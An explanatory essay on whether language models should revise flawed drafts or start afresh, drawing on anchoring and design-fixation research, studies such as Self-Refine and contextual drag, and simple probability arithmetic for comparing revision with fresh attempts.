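# Inheriting flaws when AI systems revise drafts instead of starting fresh

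## What it means to revise a draft, and how a flaw carries over

Revising means checking and improving existing work instead of starting over. People revise each other's reports, translations and code, and language models now revise human drafts and their own. Revising usually saves effort and keeps what the first attempt got right, but it can also keep the flaws. A reviser who corrects the visible slips in a draft may leave its basic mistake in place, and may end up with a worse result than someone who never saw the draft.

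Suppose a care home asks for a short program that works out how many hours each nurse worked. The first version stores the start and end of every shift as clock times, such as 22:00 and 06:00, and subtracts one from the other. A reviser notices that night shifts come out negative and adds a rule for shifts that cross midnight. The reviser also gives the variables clearer names, rejects blank entries and writes a few tests. The program now looks better to anyone reading the code, but it still counts eight hours on the autumn night when the clocks go back and the shift lasts nine. Clock times with no date or time zone cannot represent that night. The flaw is in the choice of what to store, and the midnight rule and the tests build on that choice. If a nurse complains, the obvious patch is a special rule for that one night of the year, which keeps the flawed design and makes it a little harder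 to replace.

A programmer working only from the care home's instructions might have stored full dates and times in universal time (UTC), which would have avoided the problem. But many programmers would again choose clock times alone, and some of them would forget to handle midnight, which the revised program handles correctly.

A *draft* here is any earlier attempt at a task that someone can see while producing the next version. It can be a program, an essay, a translation or a worked answer to a mathematics problem. The *reviser* is the person or model asked to check and improve the draft. A *fresh start* means doing the task again from the original instructions, without seeing the draft.

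That last condition rules out rewriting. Someone who revises a text keeps its sentences and repairs the ones that fail, whereas someone who rewrites it keeps the gist and composes new sentences. Rewriting removes clumsy wording but can preserve a mistake in the gist. For example, a programmer who reads the nurses' program, closes the file and writes a new one may well store clock times again because they have just seen it done that way.

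### Why a draft affects everything a model writes next

A language model writes by repeating one step. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and computes again. The probabilities depend on the model's *context*, which is all the text in front of it: the instructions, any draft, and whatever the model has written so far. Without a draft, each new piece comes from the distribution

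P(next piece | instructions, text so far),

and with a draft it comes from

P(next piece | instructions, draft, text so far).

The draft is an input to every step, including the steps that produce the model's criticism of it. A person can set a draft aside and partly forget it, but a model told to disregard a draft still has it in context. The draft isn't harmful in itself, since the same dependence lets the model carry over the correct parts. Asking a model to improve a text also implies that it should stay fairly close to the original.

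Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured this dependence in a very simple case. Each prompt mentioned an irrelevant number, then asked for a percentage, such as the share of United Nations members that are Asian countries. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of each of the 101 possible answers from 0% to 100%, and from these the model's average answer. Replacing a low number with a high one mostly raised that average, though by very different amounts in different models. The six models were small and are now old (GPT-2 was one, Llama-2-7B another), so the sizes of the shifts are a poor guide to current systems. The manner of the effect does carry over, and an irrelevant number can shift probability across the whole range of answers even if the model doesn't copy it.

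When a model's context contains a failed attempt at the same task, its accuracy can fall and its new errors can resemble the old ones. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) named this effect "contextual drag" in their paper of the same name.

It is easier to give a model a fresh start than a person, because an operator only has to leave the draft out of the model's context. A person who has read the draft can't choose to forget it, so a fresh start generally requires a second person.

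### Anchoring and design fixation in people

Psychologists have long known this kind of pull as *anchoring*, in which a value or text seen first draws a later judgement or product towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Rewards for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the first value and adjust it too little.

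Another of their tests is closer to revising one's own work. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few terms and adjusted from there, so their anchor was their own unfinished work rather than a misleading number someone had given them.

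Design fixation, which Jansson and Smith reported in 1991, involves designs, which are more like programs or essays than numbers are. They asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or an inexpensive spill-proof coffee cup. Half of the students first saw a sample design. As Smith recounts in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, both groups produced the same number of designs, but the students who had seen the sample were far more likely to reproduce its features, including its faults. The sample measuring cup lacked a necessary overflow device, and students who saw it tended to leave the device out too. The sample coffee cup had a mouthpiece and a leaky straw. Jansson and Smith pointed out these faults and told the students not to use straws or mouthpieces, but the students who had seen the sample still included them. Professional engineers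 also showed fixation in a further experiment.

These people saw something faulty and then made something new rather than revising it, which is closer to rewriting than to editing. The result is arguably more worrying for revision, since an editor keeps the faulty work in view and changes it directly.

In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) measured how strongly existing work influences new work, using a looser task than revision. They asked 94 psychology students to invent toys and alien creatures, and showed some of them three examples for 90 seconds beforehand. All three example toys used a ball. Balls appeared in 31% of the toys from students who had seen the examples, against 11% of the toys from the others. For tails on creatures, the figures were 37% and 15%. Electronics, which the example toys also shared, were not reliably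 more common. Most toys had no ball, even among students who had seen the examples. A ball is also not a flaw in a toy, so these figures measure how much the students' work resembled the examples, not whether the examples made it worse.

In two follow-up experiments, the effect did not weaken significantly when students did a 23-minute task between seeing the examples and starting work, or when they were told to make their ideas very different from the examples.

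The evidence on design fixation is more mixed than these results suggest. Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993), in *Fixation Effects*, reported that attempts to replicate it had largely failed, and that some of what looked like fixation was closely related to how familiar people already were with existing designs. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, did find fixation in 89 undergraduates with no design training who worked on the bicycle rack and the coffee cup. But instructions to avoid the sample's faults eliminated it, contrary to what Jansson and Smith had found. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005), in *Following the wrong footsteps*, added a second experiment with 60 people and concluded from the two together that such instructions can diminish the effect. The undergraduates in the first experiment were thinking aloud, which may have made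 the warning easier to act on, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the people in the second worked silently. Whether a warning works on people seems to depend on details of the task and the warning that nobody has identified.

Examples also do some good. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration*, pooled 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced ideas that came from fewer categories and were closer to the examples, but were also more novel. Smith also concedes that most discoveries depend on the ideas of predecessors and that it would be foolish to reject prior work as a rule. The human evidence therefore supports the modest claim that an earlier attempt makes later work more like it, in both faults and merits, sometimes even after people have been warned.

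### The arithmetic of the choice

If merits and faults both carry over, then whether to revise depends on how many of each there are. For tasks with a right and a wrong answer, five probabilities settle the matter:

- *a* is the chance that the draft is right.
- *k* is the chance that a right draft stays right after revision.
- *r* is the chance that revision repairs a wrong draft.
- *p1* is the chance that a fresh start succeeds on a task where the draft was right.
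- *p0* is the chance that a fresh start succeeds on a task where the draft was wrong.

We need two numbers to describe fresh starts because tasks differ in difficulty. If the first attempt at a task failed, the task is probably hard and a second attempt is more likely to fail too, so *p0* is normally well below *p1*.

Revising succeeds with probability *ak* + (1 − *a*)*r*. A fresh start succeeds with probability *ap1* + (1 − *a*)*p0*. Subtracting one from the other shows that revising wins when

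*a*(*k* − *p1*) > (1 − *a*)(*p0* − *r*).

The left side is the benefit of having a draft, which is the correct answers that a reviser would keep but a fresh start would lose. The right side is the harm, which is the wrong answers that a fresh start would have avoided but the reviser fails to fix.

In this invented example, *k* = 0.95, *p1* = 0.80, *p0* = 0.30 and *r* = 0.15. The table gives the chance of ending with a right answer for four values of *a*, as well as for leaving the draft alone.

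| Chance that the draft is right (*a*) | Leave it alone | Revise | Start fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Revising and starting fresh break even at *a* = 0.5. Below that, starting fresh gives better results, even though revising still improves on the draft. It is easy to misread results by comparing *r* with zero instead of *p0*. A reviser that repairs 15% of wrong drafts looks useful if the alternative is to repair none, but here a fresh start would have got 30% of the same tasks right. When drafts are very good, as in the bottom row, a reviser that spoils only one right answer in twenty does more harm than good. In this example, that begins once *a* passes 0.75.

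Anchoring affects both sides of the inequality. A reviser who accepts every draft unchanged has *k* = 1 and *r* = 0. One who ignores the draft has *k* = *p1* and *r* = *p0*, and is in effect starting fresh. A stronger pull towards the draft raises *k* and lowers *r*, so the same habit can look like prudence when the draft is good and a failure to notice errors when it is bad. But a reviser who treats the draft as evidence and learns from its mistakes could have both *k* above *p1* and *r* above *p0*, in which case revising would be better than starting fresh at every value of *a*.

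A person who knew which drafts were wrong could do better than all three columns. An *error signal* is any indication that a draft is wrong, whether from outside, like a failed test, or from the reviser's own checking. With a perfect error signal, a person could keep every right draft and start fresh only on the others. At *a* = 0.6, that succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.72, compared with 0.63 from revising everything.

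The formula leaves out the work of starting fresh, which can be substantial for a long document. It also treats a draft as wholly right or wrong, which suits a mathematics answer better than a translation with a dozen errors of varying seriousness. For work like translation, the nearest equivalent of *r* is the *catch rate*, the share of a draft's errors that the reviser removes.

### Three positions

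People who favour revising argue that even a wrong draft contains useful work, and that a capable reviser will keep the good parts and repair enough of the rest. Those who favour starting fresh argue that seeing a flawed draft makes the reviser more likely to repeat its mistakes, so *r* falls below *p0* and it is better to try again without the draft. A third group argues that neither approach is reliable without outside information, such as a test result or a retrieved document, because a reviser with only the draft and its own judgement will spoil right answers about as readily as it repairs wrong ones.

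The papers disagree about how much of a bad revision is due to the draft. A reviser may fail because of what the draft says, because the task is too hard for it, or because being asked to review something prompts needless changes. The papers also disagree about whether a reviser who knows that a draft is wrong can avoid being influenced by it, and the coffee-cup experiments already conflict on this point. Finally, they disagree about whether it matters who wrote the draft and where the review takes place, for instance whether a model does better with its own work when that work is presented as someone else's.

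## The case for revising the draft

People who favour revising argue that much of a typical draft is sound. The first version of the nurses' program reads the shift records, groups them by nurse and prints the totals, and all of that works. Anyone who discards it to fix a subtraction has to redo those parts and could make a new mistake in each.

Editing can also take less work than starting fresh, and the result can be easier to check. If a reviser changes 12 lines of a 400-line program that colleagues have already tested, a colleague checking the result has 12 lines to study instead of the 400 unfamiliar lines of a new program. Translators correct machine translations for much the same reason.

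Revising a draft saves a model effort only if it writes out just the changes. Many revision methods have the model write a critique and then the whole text again, which takes more writing than a fresh attempt. Reading only the changes is safe only if the unchanged parts are sound. In the nurses' program, the line that stores clock times would not be among the changes, so someone reading only those would miss it.

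### A model revising its own work

The best-known procedure of this kind comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. They modelled it on how people write: someone types "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague, rereads it and makes it politer. A single model does everything, with a different prompt for each step:

1. The model receives the task and writes a draft.
2. It receives the task and the draft, and writes feedback. Examples in the prompt steer it towards comments that identify a particular fault and propose a particular change.
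3. It receives the task, every earlier version and all the feedback so far, and writes a revision.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback indicates that the work is good enough or, in the experiments, until four rounds have passed.

Showing the model all its earlier drafts was meant to help it learn from its mistakes and avoid repeating them. Cheng and colleagues later described the opposite effect, contextual drag.

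In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback points out that the loop is slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, and the revised program replaces the loop with the formula. The draft only gave the model something to criticise, so "refining" here includes a good deal of rewriting.

Madaan and colleagues tested the procedure on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all now old models, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. With GPT-4, the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On a task that required sentences containing 20 to 30 given words, the score rose from 15% to 45%. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, apparently because the models couldn't find their own errors. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was "everything looks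 good" in 94% of cases.

Failures on other tasks support the same conclusion. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases from code and mathematics in which revision had not helped. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%. In the earlier arithmetic, then, *r*, the chance of repairing a wrong draft, depended mostly on diagnosis.

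Anthropic used critique and revision to produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model to identify what was harmful or illegal in its answer, and it replied that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. When they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against the idea.

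The researchers dropped the critique and paired the original prompt with the revised answer, as if the model had answered that way from the start. The pair has the same form as the original exchange, so they could repeat the process. They produced four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, choosing one of 16 written principles at random each time. They then trained a new model on the revisions from all four rounds, together with ordinary helpful answers, and followed this with reinforcement learning.

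Bai and colleagues measured the effect of repeated revision by scoring the answers with models that predict human preferences. The harmlessness score rose with each revision, while the score for helpfulness alone fell. When they read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warned that these scores become less reliable at the high values that later revisions receive.

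The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made little difference. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the instruction to remove harmful content. The revised wifi answer keeps little of the draft beyond its subject. The scores compare revisions only with the original harmful answers, so they don't show whether a fresh answer written under the same instruction would have done as well.

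### Why right passages should outlast wrong ones

*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an argument for expecting revision to help in general. It presents a method for grading a model's answers in which a second model revises the answer and a judge uses the revised version as a reference. The method works only if revision improves the text. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does because developers train language models mainly to produce good text, with little exposure to flawed text. A reviser should therefore be much more likely to keep a correct passage than an incorrect one.

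Even if that is true, it isn't enough. Suppose a draft has *R* right passages and *W* wrong ones, that a right passage stays right with probability *h*, and that a wrong passage stays wrong with probability *e*. The expected number of wrong passages after revision is

*R*(1 − *h*) + *We*,

which is an improvement on the draft only if

*W*(1 − *e*) > *R*(1 − *h*).

Revising a draft with 18 right passages and 2 wrong ones can add errors even if right passages survive more often than wrong ones. If right passages survive with probability *h* = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability *e* = 0.6, the revised text has 3 errors on average instead of 2. With *h* = 0.98 and *e* = 0.5, it has about 1.4.

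The reviser must also find the errors implausible. This is reasonable to expect when someone else wrote the draft, but a model revising its own draft made those errors because they looked probable to it. The errors must also be confined to particular passages, unlike the choice of clock times in the nurses' program.

Zhang and colleagues found that revision improved answers under favourable conditions. They used LLMBar, a collection of paired answers for testing whether a judge can recognise which one follows the instructions. On average, GPT-4o rated the original answers 3.19 and 3.25 out of 5 for correctness, and rated GPT-4 Turbo's revised versions 4.75. The reviser was a strong model working on other writers' answers, and it saw both answers in each pair while revising one of them. The rater came from the same company as the reviser, which may have inflated the result.

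They also compared revised answers with fresh ones as standards for the judge. On LLMBar, the judge picked the right answer 79.9% of the time with fresh answers and 79.0% with revised ones. On the difficult science questions of the GPQA benchmark, GPT-4o scored 70.9% with revised answers and 60.3% with fresh ones. But it scored 69.4% with no standard at all, so most of that gap comes from bad fresh answers lowering its score. A revised answer also resembles the answers being judged, which makes it easy to compare with them whether or not it is right.

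### Drawing on several attempts

The best recent results come from giving the reviser several drafts. If two drafts give conflicting answers to a mathematics problem, at least one is wrong, so comparing them reveals that there is an error, which a single draft can't do.

Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) built a method on this idea in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Lovish Madaan led this work, and Aman Madaan led Self-Refine). The model writes several drafts independently, then condenses them into a short summary of agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open questions. It uses the summary to write the next round of drafts, and the last round produces a single answer. In some versions, the model carries forward a few selected drafts instead of a summary. The researchers argue that simply telling a model to try again risks losing useful partial results. When they prompt the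 model to refine drafts, they tell it to treat the drafts as unverified but not to start from scratch.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% with one long chain of reasoning, 81.5% when it repeatedly revised a single draft, and 86.7% with the new method. This comparison gives each method the same amount of text leading to the final answer, as a measure of waiting time. It leaves out discarded drafts, so the new method produced more text in total. When the researchers counted all the text, the new method's advantage over revising one draft nearly disappeared. In the comparison they highlight, the scores were 90.6% and 90.4%, with both methods using about 442,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The new method was still much faster because it could write drafts simultaneously.

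These comparisons don't include a majority vote among independent answers using the same total compute. The closest evidence is a small analysis of four problems that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had missed. In a larger run, 3 of the 32 first drafts for one problem were right, and the method reached the right answer in 10 of 16 trials. A majority vote would probably have failed on that problem. Another problem also had 3 right first drafts, but the method solved it in only 3 of 16 trials. It never solved the two problems for which every first draft was wrong. When the researchers deliberately carried forward only wrong drafts, accuracy fell sharply.

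Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, argue more directly that an attempt with a wrong answer can contain correct steps worth reusing. Their method keeps a pool of attempts. At each step, the model repeatedly sees a few of them at random and writes an improved one, until a new pool has replaced the old. Combining just two attempts at a time did significantly better than revising one. With 16 attempts in the pool and ten steps, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 37.8% to 59.3% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, at about a tenth of the cost of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The higher score took at least 160 calls to the model, compared with one for the lower, but Venkatraman and colleagues also report that, with a smaller model, their method beat purely independent sampling on mathematics, code and other tasks. *SPIRAL*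 (2026) likewise reports that this kind of combination improves faster than majority voting as the number of parallel attempts grows. This comparison matches the number of parallel attempts but not quite the total computation, since combining them takes further work.

A stricter test was less favourable to revision. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, gave each method 60 attempts, made as independent answers, successive revisions, or five rounds of 12 combined answers. They write that earlier work, including the method of Venkatraman and colleagues, had not shown that revision with off-the-shelf models produces better answers than independent sampling. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as better. A model that combines attempts can get better at picking out a right answer already in the pool without ever reaching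 one that independent sampling would miss.

Rance and colleagues found that revision tends to get stuck. In 53.8% of runs, the model had by the fourth round entered what they call an attractor, a set of answers that later revisions rarely leave. This does no harm if the answers are right. But among pairs of runs on the same problem that both ended in attractors, 15.4% had one run stuck with only wrong answers while the other had reached a right one. When they had a second model take turns with the first, revision reached 3.3 percentage points more correct answers than independent sampling with the same amount of computation. This measure counts a problem as solved if a right answer appears in any round, so a user would still have to recognise which answer is right.

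### What the gains were measured against

Many of the gains people cite for revision are gains over a single answer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of correction methods with one direct answer from the same model. On GPQA, the methods raised the average score from 18.6% to 31.3%. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a baseline below that suggests something besides weak reasoning was holding it down. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Self-Refine raised the score from 86.5% to 91.7%, but asking the model to reason step by step, with no revision, gave 92.0%. The correction methods added little for models already trained to reason at length.

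One fresh start would not have improved on those direct answers either, because a model that answers the same prompt again is right as often as before, on average. A method that beats the first answer therefore also beats one blind retry. Such comparisons omit the value of choosing among several attempts. Four rounds of Self-Refine take up to nine calls to the model, and a user could instead use those calls to get nine independent answers and take the most common one. For programs, the user could run all nine and keep the fastest. Aman Madaan and colleagues list an earlier method that sampled 32 programs per task and kept the best. It produced a faster program for 38.3% of tasks, slightly more than Self-Refine with GPT-4, though Self-Refine used far fewer samples. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, still list evaluation at matched budgets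 among the field's central open problems.

Supporters of revision can reply that independent attempts are useful only if someone can choose well among them. Voting works for answers that can match, such as numbers, but two essays or designs hardly ever will. In one comparison by Aman Madaan and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote four outputs without feedback, and human judges preferred the refined output to all four. The judges in the study's human evaluations were the researchers themselves, though they didn't know which method had produced each output.

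As Cai and colleagues point out, sampling also leaves shared systematic errors in place, even though more attempts can average out random ones. If a model nearly always stores shifts as clock times, nine fresh programs will probably all miscount the hours on the same autumn night. A reviser at least has the faulty choice in its input and might correct it. But a model revising its own program tends to make the same choice again, which may be why Rance and colleagues made more progress when two models took turns.

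## The case for starting fresh

People who favour starting fresh expect that when a draft is wrong, revising it is less likely to succeed (probability *r*) than starting over (probability *p0*).

### Accuracy with a wrong draft in view

Cheng and colleagues measured both chances on the same questions. They used 11 models and eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two collections of general and scientific questions, a test of reasoning about code, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. Eight of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They ran the other three, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, only on the mathematics problems because of cost.

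The researchers first had the open-weight models answer every question without a draft. The three models that did best on each task supplied its drafts. They then kept only the questions to which these three had given at least two right and two wrong answers, so that each question was hard but within reach. This left 21 of the 30 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition for high school students.

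Every model answered the remaining questions with no draft, one wrong draft and two wrong drafts. The models' instructions were to check each draft step by step, stop at the first fatal mistake, declare the draft correct or incorrect, and then write a complete solution, reusing any sound ideas. The table gives the percentage of right answers on the HMMT 2025 problems for six of the models.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
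|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, lost almost two thirds of its accuracy after seeing one wrong draft. Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on mathematics, and often more on other tasks. On the Game of 24, Qwen3-32B fell from 78.5% to 43.4% with one wrong draft and to 25.5% with two. Extra attempts with the draft still in context did not make up the loss. GPT-OSS-20B's chance of getting an HMMT 2025 problem right at least once in five tries fell from 86.0% to 53.0%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong generally did not restore their accuracy.

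The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 lost about six points on the 2025 editions of HMMT and AIME, another mathematics competition, but its scores on the 2024 editions barely moved. Gemini 3 Pro lost three or four points on two of the four competitions and nothing on the others. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so losses this small are weak evidence. On HMMT 2024, wrong drafts helped one of the weakest models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose score rose from 5.1% to 7.4% with one wrong draft and to 9.8% with two. Much stronger models had written those drafts, and some of the steps in them were presumably useful to a model that could solve few of the problems alone.

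These figures describe what happens once a draft is wrong. An operator usually doesn't know that, and in a further test that mixed right and wrong drafts, right ones generally raised accuracy a great deal. How often a draft has to be right before revising pays can be worked out from the table. The researchers chose which drafts to show, so a model's accuracy without a draft is a single number *p*, whether the draft it would have seen was right or wrong. If the model kept every right draft, revising would beat a fresh start when the share of right drafts, *a*, satisfied

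*a* > (*p* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

With one draft in view, the threshold is 0.48 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.41 for GPT-5. These are close because a wrong draft hurts GPT-5 far less, but a right one also helps it far less, since it solves 91% of these problems anyway. The threshold is higher for a model that spoils some right drafts. The case for starting fresh is strongest after a known failure, such as a program that has just crashed, because *a* is then zero.

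Capable models can lose much more accuracy when nobody asks them to check. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the context of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as a user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and then asked only for a solution. Accuracy fell by 37% to 39% on average on 43 spatial reasoning problems, and by 36% to 45% on programming problems that each model had failed at first. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro never lost more than five points to a single wrong draft. The tasks differed, and Nam and colleagues limited how long Gemini could reason, so the instruction to verify in Cheng's tests may not explain the whole gap.

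### What a new answer inherits

If a draft biases later answers towards itself, they should resemble it even when they aren't copies. The similarity between two mathematical solutions is hard to measure, so Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which players combine four whole numbers to make 24, using each number once and any of the four arithmetic operations. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation at every fork. The *tree edit distance* between two answers is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one fork or tip.

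Suppose the task is to make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, using each number once, and the draft is (6 × 4) + (3 − 1), which makes 26. A reviser who changes the plus to a minus gets (6 × 4) − (3 − 1), which makes 22 and is still wrong. A correct answer, 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), is six changes away from the draft. No correct answer contains 6 × 4, but a reviser may be tempted to keep it because it already equals 24.

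Two answers to the same puzzle will share some structure by chance, so the researchers measured each wrong draft's distance both from answers a model wrote with the draft in view and from answers the same model wrote without it. The answers written with the draft in view were noticeably closer. This held when the researchers removed the prompt's permission to reuse sound ideas, and when they showed two drafts and measured the distance to the nearer one.

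The measure compares final expressions, so it reveals little about the reasoning that produced them. An answer close to the wrong one can also be correct, since in another puzzle changing one sign might be the right repair. The test does show that models inherit the arrangement of a wrong answer as well as its wording or final number, much as the revised nurses' program inherits clock times. But edit distances can't show whether that inheritance causes the fall in accuracy.

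### Revising again and again

Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly. The model first answered each question without a draft, then received its latest answer, right or wrong, as the draft for the next round. Average accuracy over 16 runs declined gradually from round to round. But when the same model answered independently and the majority answer was chosen, accuracy improved steadily as the number of answers grew.

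The researchers present this decline as a result of contextual drag, but that can't be the whole explanation. A model that merely repeated its wrong answers would stay at the same accuracy. For accuracy to fall, the model must spoil more right answers than it repairs wrong ones. If it keeps a right answer with probability *k* and repairs a wrong one with probability *r* in every round, its accuracy moves towards

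*r* / (*r* + 1 − *k*).

With *r* = 0.205, as in the table for GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy would settle at about 80% if *k* were 0.95 and about 51% if it were 0.80. Without a draft, the model scored 58.6% on those problems. The formula is only a rough guide because real questions differ in difficulty, but it suggests that a low repair rate reduces accuracy most when the model also changes right answers to wrong ones.

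Majority voting has an advantage because it draws on many answers, while a chain of revisions ends in one. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains the gap between independent and successive answers in models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. Independent answers did better on mathematics and programming, and applying the same vote or test-based selection to the answers within each chain did not close the gap.

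Long contexts were not the main cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the programming problems with no added context and 63.2% after about 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code. But the models explored less when earlier solutions were in their context. They reasoned at less length and wrote more similar solutions. On one problem, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, using nearly the same steps, when the right answer was 735. On another, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth tries, even though it kept receiving the same error from the same failed test.

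A correct example can narrow the range of answers in the same way. On one programming problem, Nam and colleagues got 27 different programs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50 tries. When a correct solution had appeared five times in the conversation as the model's own reply, all 50 tries gave the same program. That is harmless to someone who needs one working program, but not to someone who wants alternatives.

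This loss of variety also makes a common calculation unreliable. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of agents built on small models, warns against applying this formula to successive attempts in one context, because a failed action in that context makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

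### Spending the same budget on new attempts

A computer can check each attempt at a program or formal proof, so one success among many failures is enough and no vote is needed. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of repairing programs with writing new ones. A model wrote some programs, and the researchers ran them against tests. For each program that failed, the model saw the program and the error message, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a repaired version. The researchers compared this method with writing the same total number of programs independently.

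The result depended on how the model divided its attempts between writing first programs and repairing them. On 300 programming tasks from the APPS collection, GPT-4 wrote ten first programs per task and repaired each one once. Its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. When it wrote two first programs per task and repaired each ten times, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent programs. Writing more first programs made it more likely that one was close enough to correct to be worth repairing. Poor diagnosis of errors was the bottleneck, as it was for Self-Refine. When human programmers explained the errors in 40 failed programs, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 explained them.

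The early evidence was close to a draw, and it came from models that are long out of date. Later tests of small models mostly favoured new attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that, with the same number of tokens, repeated sampling outperformed both Self-Refine and Reflexion, a method in which a model writes itself a lesson after each failure. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports much the same result for small code models, with blind resampling outperforming self-repair.

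*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) tested whether models do better on a second attempt with or without their failed work in view. Two models wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and each had four more tries at problems it had already failed. Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model run with its extended reasoning switched off, solved 45 of 167 problems without its failed proof and the error message, and 40 with them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist in proofs, solved 34 of 137 without them and 12 with them. When DeepSeek-Prover was given the failed proof but not the error message, 60.8% of its new proofs copied the failed one.

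For Qwen, the gap of five problems is small. Single attempts succeeded about equally often with or without the failed proof, but the successes with it were concentrated on fewer problems. Much of the harm came from fifty failed proofs written in the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version that the checker rejects. Seeing one led the model to write in that syntax again. When the prompt left out the error message, these fifty problems accounted for nearly all the harm.

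Li and Li then had each model make up to 64 successive attempts on 11 problems, with earlier proofs and error messages accumulating in its context. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs, compared with an estimated 62.8% for 64 independent attempts, though with so few problems this difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover's figures were 24.5% and 75.3%, a gap too large to dismiss. Revision also required Qwen to process more text, with an average of about 9,100 tokens per attempt when the history was included, compared with 115 for an independent attempt.

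### Clearing the history partway through

An operator can also let a model revise for a while and then start fresh. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, proposed a way to choose the moment. They assume that the effectiveness of debugging falls by a constant proportion with each attempt,

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀e^(−*λt*),

where *E*₀ is the share of tasks that the model solves at first, *t* counts the attempts and *λ* is the rate of decay. Effectiveness has then fallen by *θ* percent after

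*t* = ln(100 / (100 − *θ*)) / *λ*

attempts, rounded up to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B, *λ* is about 1.11, so effectiveness has halved after 0.62 attempts, which rounds up to one. It has fallen by 80% after 1.44 attempts, which rounds up to two. At the chosen point, the operator deletes the history and gives the model the original problem again. The total stays at six attempts.

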